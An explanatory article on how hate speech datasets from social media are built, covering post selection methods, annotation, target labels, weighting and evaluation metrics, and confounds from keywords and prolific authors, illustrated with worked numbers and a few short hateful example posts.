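# Hate speech datasets from social media: how posts are selected, which targets are labelled, and what is documented

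## What a hate speech dataset is and why hateful posts are hard to collect

A hate speech dataset is a collection of posts, mostly from social media, that people called annotators have read and labelled as hateful or not. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group such as a race, a religion or a gender. Classifiers are programs that learn from the annotators' labels to give new posts a label or a score.

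Platforms want such programs because moderators can't read every post, and many companies use them to pick out posts for a human to review. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, name two other uses: measuring how much abuse there is and how it spreads, and finding victims who need support. Researchers also run several classifiers on the same dataset to see which does best. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, sorted 135 datasets by their creators' stated goals and found that 39 were meant to support automation or model building, 20 to serve as benchmarks and 16 to yield insight into hate itself. One dataset seldom serves for both training and measurement, because training a classifier requires many varied examples of hate, while measuring hate on a platform requires posts in their natural proportions.

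Most of the posts come from Twitter, now X. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets from papers published up to March 2022. Twitter supplied posts for 272 of them (55%), YouTube for 54, Facebook for 50 and Reddit for 40 (8%). Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets, of which 70 used posts from Twitter and 10 used posts from Reddit. The two reviews probably share many datasets, so their counts are not independent. Newer work relies on much the same datasets. *When Does Hate Transfer* (2026), which compares hate speech detection across languages, uses mostly Twitter datasets, with posts from roughly 2016 to 2023.

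### Hate speech and offensive language

Offensive language is insult or profanity that does not attack anyone for belonging to a group. Rudeness is a poor way to tell it apart from hate speech. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" as an example of an offensive tweet and "Venezuelans are useless" as an example of a hateful one, though neither contains a swear word.

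Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built an early dataset around this distinction in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They had noticed that people use slurs while quoting rap lyrics or playing video games, and that earlier datasets often counted such posts as hate. So they took about 25,000 tweets containing words from a list of hate terms and asked annotators to label each one hateful, merely offensive or neither. The majority of annotators called 76% of the tweets offensive and only 5% hateful. Annotators tended to judge racist and homophobic slurs hateful but sexist ones only offensive.

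Definitions of hate speech differ because people write them for different purposes. Platforms define hate to moderate it. Academics often fit the definition to their research question, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025). *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) notes that the list of protected groups also varies with culture, law and people's sensitivities.

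Annotators' instructions reflect these differences, so a post labelled "hateful" in one dataset might be labelled "offensive" in another. Wang and colleagues found no definition for 23 of their 135 datasets.

### From post to record

Suppose that on 14 March 2025 someone posts "Muslims don't belong in this town, drive them all out" in the subreddit for Harlowbridge, an invented town. A subreddit is a Reddit community with its own topic, rules and moderators.

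A research team studying local politics downloads all 400,000 posts from one month in five town subreddits. These posts are the population from which the dataset is drawn, so it cannot include anything posted elsewhere or in another month.

The team cannot read all 400,000 posts, so it has to select some. It searches for thirty words, including "Muslims", finds 10,000 posts that contain at least one of them, and draws 2,000 of those at random. The inclusion probability, which is the chance that a given post in the population enters the dataset, is one in five for posts with a listed word and zero for all others. A neighbour's post saying "get rid of that lot at the mosque" could not be included if "mosque" was not on the list.

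Three annotators read the post, following the same written instructions. Two mark it as hateful, while the third sees it as an angry outburst and marks it as offensive. When asked whom the post attacks, the first two write "Muslims". This answer is a target label, which records an annotator's judgement of which group a particular post attacks. The group itself is called the target identity.

The team merges the three judgements into one label by majority vote, as was done for 48 of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' review. Other teams bring in extra annotators (27 datasets), hold a meeting (8) or discard the posts on which annotators disagree (9). The choice of rule can greatly change how many posts are labelled hateful. In Davidson and colleagues' data, 5% of tweets were hateful by majority vote but only 1.3% by unanimous vote.

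The last step is to release the dataset. Some teams publish the text with identifying details removed. Others publish only each post's ID number, which lets users withdraw a post by deleting it but leaves later researchers without any post that has since disappeared. Since platforms remove hateful posts more readily than harmless ones, a dataset of IDs probably loses its hateful posts fastest. Yu and colleagues also could not obtain 21 of 251 publicly offered datasets because the links were wrong or had expired.

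A full record of the Harlowbridge post would look like this:

| Field | Value | Often absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Muslims don't belong in this town, drive them all out." | No, though some releases give only an ID |
| Votes | 2 hateful, 1 offensive | Varies |
| Label | Hateful | No |
| Target label | Muslims | **Yes** |
| Source community | Reddit, the Harlowbridge subreddit | **Yes** |
| Date | 14 March 2025 | **Yes** |
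| Selection method | Matched the search word "Muslims"; one in five matching posts drawn at random | **Yes** |

Real records often contain less information. The public version of Davidson and colleagues' data, *Hate Speech and Offensive Language* on the sharing site Hugging Face, contains the text, label and votes for each tweet. It has no field for target, date, source or selection, and the data collection and annotation entries on its information page read "More Information Needed". The 2017 paper describes how the tweets were found but does not identify which search word brought in each one.

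Some datasets keep fuller records. *Measuring Hate Speech* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) covers eight kinds of target identity, divided into 42 subgroups. It also keeps the judgements of 7,912 annotators on 39,565 comments as 135,556 separate rows, so users can see who disagreed. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, has fields for each tweet's year and target.

### What a score measures

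On a platform where one post in a hundred is hateful, a program that calls every post harmless is right 99% of the time and finds nothing. Plain accuracy is therefore of little use, and researchers count two kinds of success separately. Take an invented test on 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful according to the annotators:

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 60 | 45 | 105 |
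| Classifier does not flag it | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 60 of 105, or 0.57. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.59. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be a misleading 0.55.

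Many papers report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes. In the table, the harmless posts are easy to classify and have an F1 of 0.95, which raises macro F1 to 0.77 even though the F1 for hate is only 0.59. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90, but for hate speech alone they were 0.44 and 0.61.

A program's score can also stay nearly the same when many of its predictions change. *To Jev or Not* (2026) compares programs' predictions on hate speech datasets with and without a definition of hate chosen to suit each dataset. Supplying the definition changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of the predictions. In one case, 19.1% of predictions changed but macro F1 moved by 0.7 points, because the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

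### The arithmetic of rarity

The simplest way to build a dataset is random sampling, in which every post in a defined population has the same chance of selection. But a random sample contains few hateful posts because their prevalence, or share of all posts in the population, is low. Tonneau and colleagues found an average prevalence of 0.7% in random samples of tweets from a single day in 2022.

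At that rate, 20,000 random posts hold about 140 hateful ones. If seven groups were attacked equally often, each would have only 20 posts to test with. If a classifier found 12 of those 20, its measured recall for that group would be 0.60, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. In practice, attacks are not spread evenly, so some groups would have fewer than 20 posts.

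Finding 1,000 hateful posts takes 1,000 ÷ 0.007, or about 143,000 posts. With three annotators for each post, that makes some 429,000 judgements. At ten seconds apiece they add up to almost 1,200 hours, nearly all of it spent on posts that turn out not to be hateful. The bill depends heavily on the population. Tonneau and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.4% among English tweets and 1.0% among German ones:

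| Prevalence | Hateful posts in 20,000 | For each of seven equal groups | Posts needed for 1,000 hateful ones | Judgements, three annotators per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (English tweets) | 80 | 11 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 0.7% (average) | 140 | 20 | 143,000 | 429,000 |
| 1.0% (German tweets) | 200 | 29 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

In one Kenyan sample, three annotators each read 20,000 tweets and found 31 hateful ones in total. A team could save money by having one annotator screen every post and the other two read only the suspicious ones, but then the other two would never see any hateful posts the first one missed.

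This workload is why most creators turn to focused sampling, in which they choose places, search words or users likely to turn up hate. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) gives the same reason, and puts hateful and offensive posts together at generally under 3% of social media content. Even Davidson and colleagues' word list, which mostly brought in tweets that were offensive but not hateful, yielded 5% hateful ones. At that rate, collecting 1,000 hateful posts takes 20,000 posts and 60,000 judgements, a seventh of the work.

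But a higher share of hateful posts also changes the scores. The classifier in the invented test caught 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If it performed at the same rates on 100,000 random posts with a prevalence of 0.7%, it would flag 420 of the 700 hateful posts and 4,965 of the 99,300 non-hateful ones. Recall would still be 0.60, but the different mix of posts would by itself lower precision from 0.57 to 0.08 and F1 from 0.59 to 0.14.

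Anyone who wants to interpret a score therefore needs to know how the posts were chosen and whom the hateful ones attack, and many datasets lack one or both. Yu and colleagues found an explicit account of the collection procedure for only 34.6% of their 492 datasets. Without one, a user cannot tell how a score would carry over to the posts on a platform. 36% of the datasets name no target group, while others name groups in their definition of hate but attach no target labels to the posts. A recall of 0.60 on such data may mean that the classifier finds six in ten attacks on every group, or nearly all attacks on women and hardly any on Muslims.

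## Choosing how to select posts for labelling

The selection method determines which posts can reach the annotators. With a narrower search, a team finds more hateful posts per hour of labelling but misses more kinds of hate.

### How often creators use each method

Keyword search is the most common way to select posts. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of their 135 datasets relied on searches for words or hashtags, 26 on particular pages or communities, and 25 on particular users. The counts overlap because 47 datasets combined two or more methods. Some combinations select only posts that meet every condition, such as a tweet by a chosen user that also contains a listed word, while others select any post that meets at least one.

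Yu and colleagues found a different order, with random sampling slightly more common than keywords among the 170 datasets that explicitly describe their collection procedure.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how reviewers classify mixed procedures. A keyword search often returns more posts than a team can label, so the team labels a random sample of the matches. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the traditional practice. The Harlowbridge team drew 2,000 of its 10,000 matching posts this way, so a reviewer could reasonably classify its dataset under either keyword search or random sampling. Wang and colleagues mention random sampling only among "other filtering methods", with four examples, so they may have counted most such datasets under keywords. The two reviews also cover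 different datasets, and Yu and colleagues' ranking leaves out the two thirds of datasets for which they found no explicit procedure.

The term "random sampling" can also describe a narrow selection. Rahman and colleagues report on a team that drew posts uniformly at random from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum the team had chosen for its hateful content.

### Random sampling, plain and boosted

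On Twitter, researchers could draw random samples from a stream that carried about 1% of all tweets. Such a sample contains hate speech in its natural proportions, including hate speech without slurs and hate speech from people who rarely post it.

Which posts a sample leaves out depends on the filters a team applies before drawing it. Rahman and colleagues removed retweets and every tweet with a link or a short video, and kept a tweet only if two language-detection programs both classed it as English. Their dataset therefore excludes hateful comments posted with a link to a news story, and probably most posts that mix English with another language.

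The drawback of random sampling is that annotators have to read many harmless posts. In one Wikipedia study that Rahman and colleagues describe, only 0.9% of 37,000 random comments, or about 330, contained a personal attack. The team added 78,000 comments by users Wikipedia had blocked.

A few dataset creators neither sample posts nor annotate them. Nearly all the datasets with millions of entries in Wang and colleagues' review consist of every comment from a site, labelled with the moderators' decisions. Such a dataset costs little to build, but its labels show which comments moderators removed, whatever the reason.

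A compromise is to take a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, call this boosted random sampling. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 32 million tweets from the 1% stream between 30 March and 9 April 2017.
2. They removed spam, retweets without new text, tweets with hardly any text and tweets in other languages.
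3. They ran a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, and counted the words that appeared in either of two dictionaries of hateful and offensive terms.
4. They drew 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that were strongly negative and contained at least one word from the dictionaries.
5. They mixed the two groups and had five people judge each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal.

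Boosting increased the share of at least the abusive tweets. Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones. They reported figures of about 35% for abusive tweets in the boosted group and about 4% for abusive or hateful tweets in the random group. These appear to be percentages of all 20,000 tweets, since abusive and hateful tweets together made up almost half of the total. If so, about 70% of the boosted tweets were abusive, while about 8% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful.

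But the conditions for the boost favour strongly worded, profane posts. Calmly worded hate could enter the dataset only through the random draw, where it remains rare, so a classifier would be trained on plenty of swearing but little polite contempt.

The published dataset is also larger than the 80,000 judged tweets. Rahman and colleagues found 100,000 tweets in it and learned from its creators that they had collected another 20,000 after the paper came out. Removing duplicates left 91,951. Founta and colleagues had written that they planned to add more boosted tweets, so the random share of the published file may not be seven eighths.

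### Keywords and hashtags

Teams that select posts by keyword search usually compile their word list by reading posts or take it from an existing dictionary.

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs against religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities, and noted which other terms recurred in the hateful results. This gave them 17 search terms. Some were slurs, but others were ordinary words or slogans, such as "immigrant", "notallmen" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They also noted a few prolific users. Over two months they retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them, 3,383 as sexist and 1,972 as racist.

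In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, 32% of the tweets are hateful. At the 0.7% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues measured, finding as many hateful tweets by random sampling would have meant reading about 765,000 tweets. The comparison is rough because Waseem and Hovy define hate speech broadly, but it explains the appeal of their selection method.

The harmless tweets in such a dataset are also useful. Waseem and Hovy wanted tweets that contained suspicious words but were not offensive, such as one arguing against a ban on Muslims entering a country. A classifier needs such examples to learn that the word "Muslims" is not itself a sign of hate.

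Davidson and colleagues took their list of terms from Hatebase, a website where users submit terms they consider hateful. They searched Twitter for tweets containing these terms, identified the 33,458 users who had written them, and downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. The labelled tweets are a random sample of those in the timelines that contained a listed term, so they exclude any user the first search missed.

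Few of the tweets selected using Hatebase were hateful, partly because the list included words like "bird" and "charlie", which people seldom use hatefully. Davidson and colleagues recommend a smaller list with higher precision. Another team cut more than 750 Hatebase terms to 51, dropping "pancake" among others. Yu and colleagues later adapted that shorter list.

Shortening the keyword list leaves fewer harmless posts to label, but it also excludes hateful posts that contain none of the remaining words. The hateful posts that a search does find often share a few topics and authors, because the search returns whatever people are discussing with those words. In Waseem and Hovy's data, for example, all 1,972 racist tweets came from nine users.

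### Communities and named users

A team can also choose a place where it expects hate and collect whatever people write there. Wang and colleagues distinguish between collecting by page, which gathers the comments that a subreddit, Facebook page or prominent account receives, and collecting by user, which gathers the posts that a person sends. Researchers could use a politician's account either way, collecting the replies to see how strangers address the politician or the politician's own tweets to see how the politician addresses others.

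Both approaches find hateful posts that contain no listed word. In the Harlowbridge subreddit, a team that collected every comment from a thread about the new mosque would find "get rid of that lot" without having to guess the phrase in advance. The team would also have the surrounding conversation, which annotators often need to tell who "that lot" refers to.

Selecting posts by community or user requires someone to know in advance which communities or people are hateful, and any errors or gaps in that knowledge carry over into the data. Rahman and colleagues describe a study that looked for Twitter users who called themselves racist, or whom the researchers judged racist from the news sources they followed. This selection leaves out people who say hateful things but don't consider themselves prejudiced. Selecting by source also ties the label to the source. If most hateful posts come from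 one subreddit and most harmless ones from another, a classifier can score well by recognising the subreddit.

### Posts picked out by an existing classifier

A classifier trained on older data can score every post in a population, so that annotators read mainly the high-scoring posts. Seven datasets in Wang and colleagues' review used score thresholds, and *Measuring Hate Speech* also drew on a model's scores. Scoring millions of posts costs little compared with labelling them. The weakness is that the classifier favours posts similar to those labelled hateful in its older training data.

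HASOC, a competition in which teams build classifiers for the same data, shows how this can go wrong. To avoid hand-made word lists in the 2020 edition, Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020, *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*) trained a classifier on earlier datasets. They deliberately kept it weak, with an F1 of around 0.5, presumably so that its mistakes would add variety. They ran it on archived tweets from May 2019 and took every tweet it flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest.

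The English version of the classifier flagged about 2,600 of 35,000 tweets. Of the 3,708 English tweets in the final training data, only 158 (4%) were hateful, while 321 insulted individuals and 1,377 were merely profane. This is probably because the earlier datasets had put hate, insults and profanity into one class, so the classifier learned to find all three and mostly found profanity, the most common of the three.

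The yield also varied by language. The Hindi version flagged about 24% of tweets and the German one about 1%, and Mandl and colleagues had to go through the whole month's archive to get enough German tweets.

A team that labels only the top scorers learns nothing about the posts that the classifier overlooks. *ParsHate*, published in September 2026, has a design that deals with this by sampling at every level of score. Its creators started from an archive holding 1% of each day's tweets from 2013 to 2022. They removed retweets, duplicates and very short posts, which reduced 47 million Persian tweets to 29 million, and had a classifier give each one a probability of being hateful. For each of the ten years they then selected 1,000 tweets:

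- 500 at random, to represent what people wrote that year;
- 500 by score, with 50 drawn at random from each of ten bands (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on up to 1).

Three annotators labelled every tweet without relying on the scores. Sampling from the score bands provides clear cases of hate, borderline cases, and some low-scoring posts that may include hate the classifier missed. This method uses no keyword list, although the classifier may have picked up the biases of older lists from its training data.

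Only the random half of the sample can preserve the "natural label distributions" that the creators say the design preserves. In the other half, a tenth of the posts have a score above 0.9, surely a far larger share than among Persian tweets overall. The 31% of tweets that annotators found hateful therefore depends on how the two halves were combined and does not measure the prevalence of hate on Persian Twitter.

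The creators describe the proportion of hateful tweets as rising from 5.9% in the earliest year to a peak of 15.6%. These cannot be the percentages of each year's tweets that were hateful, because those average 31% over the ten years. They make sense as each year's share of the roughly 3,100 hateful tweets in the dataset, which would mean that about 180 of the first year's 1,000 tweets were hateful and about 480 of the peak year's.

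Even that rise may be partly due to how the tweets were selected. A classifier from the same research group had an F1 of 58 out of 100 on tweets from 2013 and 88 on tweets from 2022. If the classifier that sorted the tweets into bands was also worse on older tweets, its upper bands for the early years would have contained fewer truly hateful posts. The randomly selected half of each year's tweets would show the trend more reliably.

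### Pooling and active learning

Pooling makes the selection of posts depend less on any single classifier. The method comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents in a collection are relevant to a query, but they cannot read the whole collection. Instead, they have many different search engines rank the documents, pool the top results from each and judge only those. A document that one engine ranks too low can still enter the pool through another.

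Rahman and colleagues saw that hate speech poses a similar problem, since it is rare and people disagree about it, just as they do about relevance. They adapted the method as follows:

1. They collected a random sample of tweets from May and June 2017, which came to about 13.6 million after filtering.
2. They took five types of classifier, from simple word-based ones to a neural language model, and trained each on five earlier datasets. This made 25 trained classifiers.
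3. Each of the 25 gave every tweet a score.
4. A tweet went into the pool if at least one classifier scored it above a set threshold.
5. They drew tweets from the pool at random until the labelling budget ran out.

They originally labelled only the highest-scoring tweets, but this found a narrower range of hate, so they switched to the random draw in the last step. Lowering the threshold lets more varied posts into the pool, but also more harmless ones.

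Rahman and colleagues labelled 9,667 tweets, about half of them in pilot rounds. Three annotators judged each tweet, and the total cost was about $5,000, or roughly 17 cents per judgement. Founta and colleagues started at half a cent per judgement, but their annotators mainly picked labels from a list, while Rahman and colleagues had annotators mark the hostile words and name the target before choosing a label. The annotators' task can therefore affect the cost as much as the selection method does.

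In the final round, 14.1% of the tweets were hateful, about twenty times the prevalence in Tonneau and colleagues' random samples. To see whether pooling also found hate that a word search would miss, Rahman and colleagues calculated what they call relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (hateful posts without a known hate word) ÷ (hateful posts with one)

Rahman and colleagues' dataset reached 14.6, meaning it had about 15 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one. Founta and colleagues' dataset reached 10.4. Rahman and colleagues put datasets collected purely by keyword at zero, but this is more by definition than by measurement, since a search term like "MKR" isn't really a hate word.

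The figure of 14.6 probably understates how much hate lacks such words. The 25 classifiers had been trained mostly on data collected through keyword searches, so they would have been better at finding hate that contained the familiar words. A hateful tweet that all 25 scored below the threshold could not be selected. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on earlier datasets as an important limitation, and it is worst for languages that have few or no such datasets.

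Active learning does not require earlier datasets. A team labels a small number of posts and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then selects the next posts to label, either those it scores as most likely to be hateful or those it classifies with the least confidence. The team retrains it on the enlarged set and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

Rahman and colleagues simulated active learning on the 4,725 pooled tweets that remained after they discarded inconsistent judgements. Starting from five hateful and five harmless tweets, the better versions found about 80% of the hateful tweets after half of the labelling. Picking the tweets most likely to be hateful worked better than picking those whose classification was most uncertain. One in seven tweets in the pool was hateful, a far higher share than in the full collection. Rahman and colleagues expect active learning to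 do better on the full collection because it would have more posts to choose from, but the study did not test whether it could find the rarer hateful posts there from only ten starting examples.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

All focused methods inflate the share of hateful posts, but a team can correct for this if it knows each post's inclusion probability. The team weights each labelled post by 1 divided by its inclusion probability, which is the number of posts in the population that it represents. For example, a post with an inclusion probability of one in five has a weight of 5. The estimated number of hateful posts in the population is the sum of the weights of the posts labelled hateful.

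Take an invented population of one million posts, of which 20,000 match a keyword list. A team labels 1,000 of the matching posts and 1,000 of the others, drawing at random within each group:

| | Matching posts | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the population | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hateful posts in the population | 6,000 (30%) | 1,960 (0.2%) | 7,960 (0.8%) |
| Posts labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
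| Hateful posts among those labelled | 300 | 2 | 302 (15.1%) |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 20 | 1 in 980 | |
| Weight | 20 | 980 | |
| Weighted estimate of hateful posts | 300 × 20 = 6,000 | 2 × 980 = 1,960 | 7,960 (0.8%) |

The raw hate rate of 15.1% is nearly twenty times too high, and weighting corrects it to 0.8%. The weighted counts also show that the keyword list misses 1,960 of 7,960 hateful posts, about a quarter, which a team could not have discovered by labelling only matching posts.

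Weighting also changes classifier scores. Suppose a classifier finds 240 of the 300 hateful posts with a keyword and misses both of those without one. Its unweighted recall is 240 ÷ 302, or 0.79. Its weighted recall is 240 × 20 ÷ 7,960, or 0.60.

The weighted estimates are imprecise because a quarter of the estimated hate is extrapolated from only two posts. Finding two hateful posts among 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.02% to 0.7% (a 95% confidence interval), or between 240 and 7,100 hateful posts among 980,000. Even if the count of 6,000 hateful posts that match the keywords were exact, the overall prevalence could lie between 0.6% and 1.3%, and the share of hate that the keywords miss between 4% and 54%. If the true rate were 0.2%, there would be about a one in seven chance that the team would find no hateful posts among the 1,000 and conclude that its keywords missed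 none.

The team can narrow the estimate by labelling more of the posts that do not match the keywords. With 10,000 of them instead of 1,000, it would expect to find about 20 hateful ones and could place the prevalence between roughly 0.7% and 0.9%. A plain random sample of 11,000 posts, the same total, would give a range of about 0.6% to 1.0%. The keyword search makes a bigger difference to the number of hateful posts available for training, which would be about 320 with the search and 88 without it.

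Each selection method gives a different answer to the question of which posts can enter and how likely they are to do so:

| Method | Posts that cannot enter | Inclusion probability of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | Posts drawn ÷ posts in the population |
| Keywords | Those without a listed word | Posts drawn ÷ matching posts |
| Communities or users | Those from anywhere or anyone else | Posts drawn ÷ posts from the chosen sources |
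| Score bands | None, if the team samples every band | Posts drawn from the band ÷ posts in the band |
| Pooling | Those that every classifier scores below the threshold | Posts drawn ÷ posts in the pool |
| Active learning | Varies with the labels given along the way | Usually unknown |

Weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of being selected. A pooled dataset, for example, can support an estimate of the hate in the pool but not in the millions of tweets outside it. Weighting cannot correct for active learning either, because the program takes the post at the top of its ranking instead of drawing posts at random. In both cases, a team can add a separate random sample from the whole population and use that for its estimates.

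When a dataset combines selection methods, a post's inclusion probability depends on all of them. Suppose a post has a 0.2 probability of being selected by a keyword search and, independently, a 0.5 probability of being selected through its author. The probability that neither method selects it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so its inclusion probability is 0.6 and its weight is about 1.7. To calculate this, a team has to record every method that could have selected the post, including those that did not.

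Several of the best-known datasets do not report the numbers needed for such a correction. Davidson and colleagues report how many tweets were in the timelines but not how many of those contained a listed term. Waseem and Hovy do not explain how they chose 16,914 tweets from the 136,052 they retrieved. Users could weight *ParsHate* if they knew how many of each year's tweets fell into each band and which labelled tweets came from the random half.

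Nobody can reconstruct these numbers from the labelled posts alone. If the team in the example published only its 2,000 posts and their labels, readers couldn't tell whether 20,000 or 200,000 posts in the population matched the keywords. With 200,000 matches, the weights would be 200 and 800, and the same 302 hateful posts would give an estimated prevalence of 6.2% instead of 0.8%.

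## How keyword and author selection distorts a dataset

When the hateful posts in a dataset cover only a few topics and come from only a few authors, a classifier can score well by recognising the topic or the author instead of the hate. A feature that correlates with the label only because of how a team selected its posts is called a confound.

Suppose people in a town were arguing about parking at a new mosque when the posts were collected. A search for "Muslims" would find many posts from that argument but few of the town's other posts about parking. Most posts in the dataset that mention "parking" might then be hateful, and a classifier trained on them would learn to treat the word as a sign of hate.

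### One classifier on six datasets

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed how much such confounds can inflate a score. They ran FastText, a program that classifies a text by its words, on six datasets. To make the datasets comparable, they merged hate speech and offensive language into one class, "abusive". They split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

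Waseem and Hovy created one of the datasets, and Founta and colleagues created another. The largest consists of Wikipedia comments from a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The other three are named after their first authors, Razavi, Warner and Kumar.

| Dataset | Posts | Abusive | Selection | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
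| Kaggle | 312,737 | 9.6% | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | 59,357 | 14.1% | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | 1,525 | 31.9% | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | 3,438 | 14.3% | By topic | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,165 | 35.3% | By topic | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | 15,000 | 58.1% | By topic | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Abuse that contains no abusive word, such as sarcasm or a stereotype, is harder to detect. As expected, the classifier's F1 score falls as the share of abusive posts containing an abusive word falls, except on Waseem and Hovy's data. Fewer than half of the abusive tweets in that dataset contain an abusive word, yet the classifier scored almost nine points higher on it than on the Warner data.

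### Words tied to a label

To find the reason, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log₂ [share of posts with both ÷ (share with the word × share with the label)]

Suppose annotators labelled 400 of the 2,000 Harlowbridge posts hateful, and "parking" occurs in 50 posts, 40 of them labelled hateful. The share of posts with both the word and the label is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 0.02. If the two were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.025 × 0.2, or 0.005. The actual share is 4 times the expected one, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. A PMI of zero means the word and the label are unrelated, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often than expected by chance.

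PMI doesn't distinguish a confound from a real sign of hate. If "scum" occurred in 25 posts, 20 of them hateful, its PMI would also be 2, so somebody has to read the list and judge each word. PMI also favours rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a hateful post, has a PMI of log₂ 5, or 2.3, and so ranks above "parking". Leaving out words that occur in fewer than, say, ten posts therefore helps.

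In Founta and colleagues' data, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse are nearly all swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of the sexist tweets in that dataset are about whether women should commentate on football, and it contains hardly any other tweets about the sport.

The other datasets selected by topic have similar problems. In the Warner data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the words most indicative of abuse because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occur in abusive posts. In the Kumar data, common Arabic personal names are associated with abuse.

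Wiegand and colleagues then collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport and tested the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data on them. It flagged 70% (about 350) as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% (25) were. Even if the classifier caught all 25, its precision was no higher than 0.07. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose words they expected to mislead the classifier.

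They also retrained after removing 25 topic words that had no bearing on abuse, and F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead removed the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used, it fell to 76.3. The first result is clearer evidence of a confound, because some of the search terms are slurs, which a classifier should take into account. But others are hashtags that were associated with a label only because of who used them, such as "WomenAgainstFeminism" with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

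Even 74.7 is probably too high, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 words with the highest PMI, and removing words does not correct for how authors were selected.

### A few prolific authors

One author wrote 99% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, and two authors wrote over 70% of the sexist ones. Even without usernames, a classifier can benefit from this by learning an author's style and favourite subjects from the text.

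For *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete downloaded the dataset in late 2018, when 14,949 tweets were still available. Two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. The paper attributes 44% of the sexist tweets to one user and 96% of the racist tweets to another.

Consider a program that recognises those two users and does nothing else. It labels one user's tweets sexist, the other's racist and everybody else's harmless. Of 1,000 tweets, about 200 are sexist, 120 racist and 680 neither:

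| Class | Tweets | Program's labels | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 200 | 88 | 88 | 0.61 |
| Racist | 120 | 115 | 115 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 680 | 797 | 680 | 0.92 |

The macro F1 is 0.84. Arango and colleagues report 0.87, perhaps because they used unrounded counts. With either score, a program that has no information about hate speech would appear to perform respectably.

They then re-examined two published classifiers, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar, whose reported F1 scores on this dataset were above 90. Both teams had let test data leak into training. The first had learned its representations of words from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The second had copied the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet landed on both sides. Arango and colleagues corrected these errors and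 then made the tests stricter:

| Test | Badjatiya, macro F1 | Agrawal and Awekar, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leaks corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tested on HatEval, a different dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The last two rows use two classes, hateful or not, instead of three, so the comparison is not exact, but the drop is far too large for this difference to explain. When the training and test sets shared no authors, one classifier found 15% of the hateful tweets and the other found 4%.

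These low scores mostly concern sexism. The training data always contained at least 85% of each class, so it had to include the user who wrote 96% of the racist tweets, leaving at most 4% for testing. No split of this dataset could show how well a classifier detects racism from users it has not seen before.

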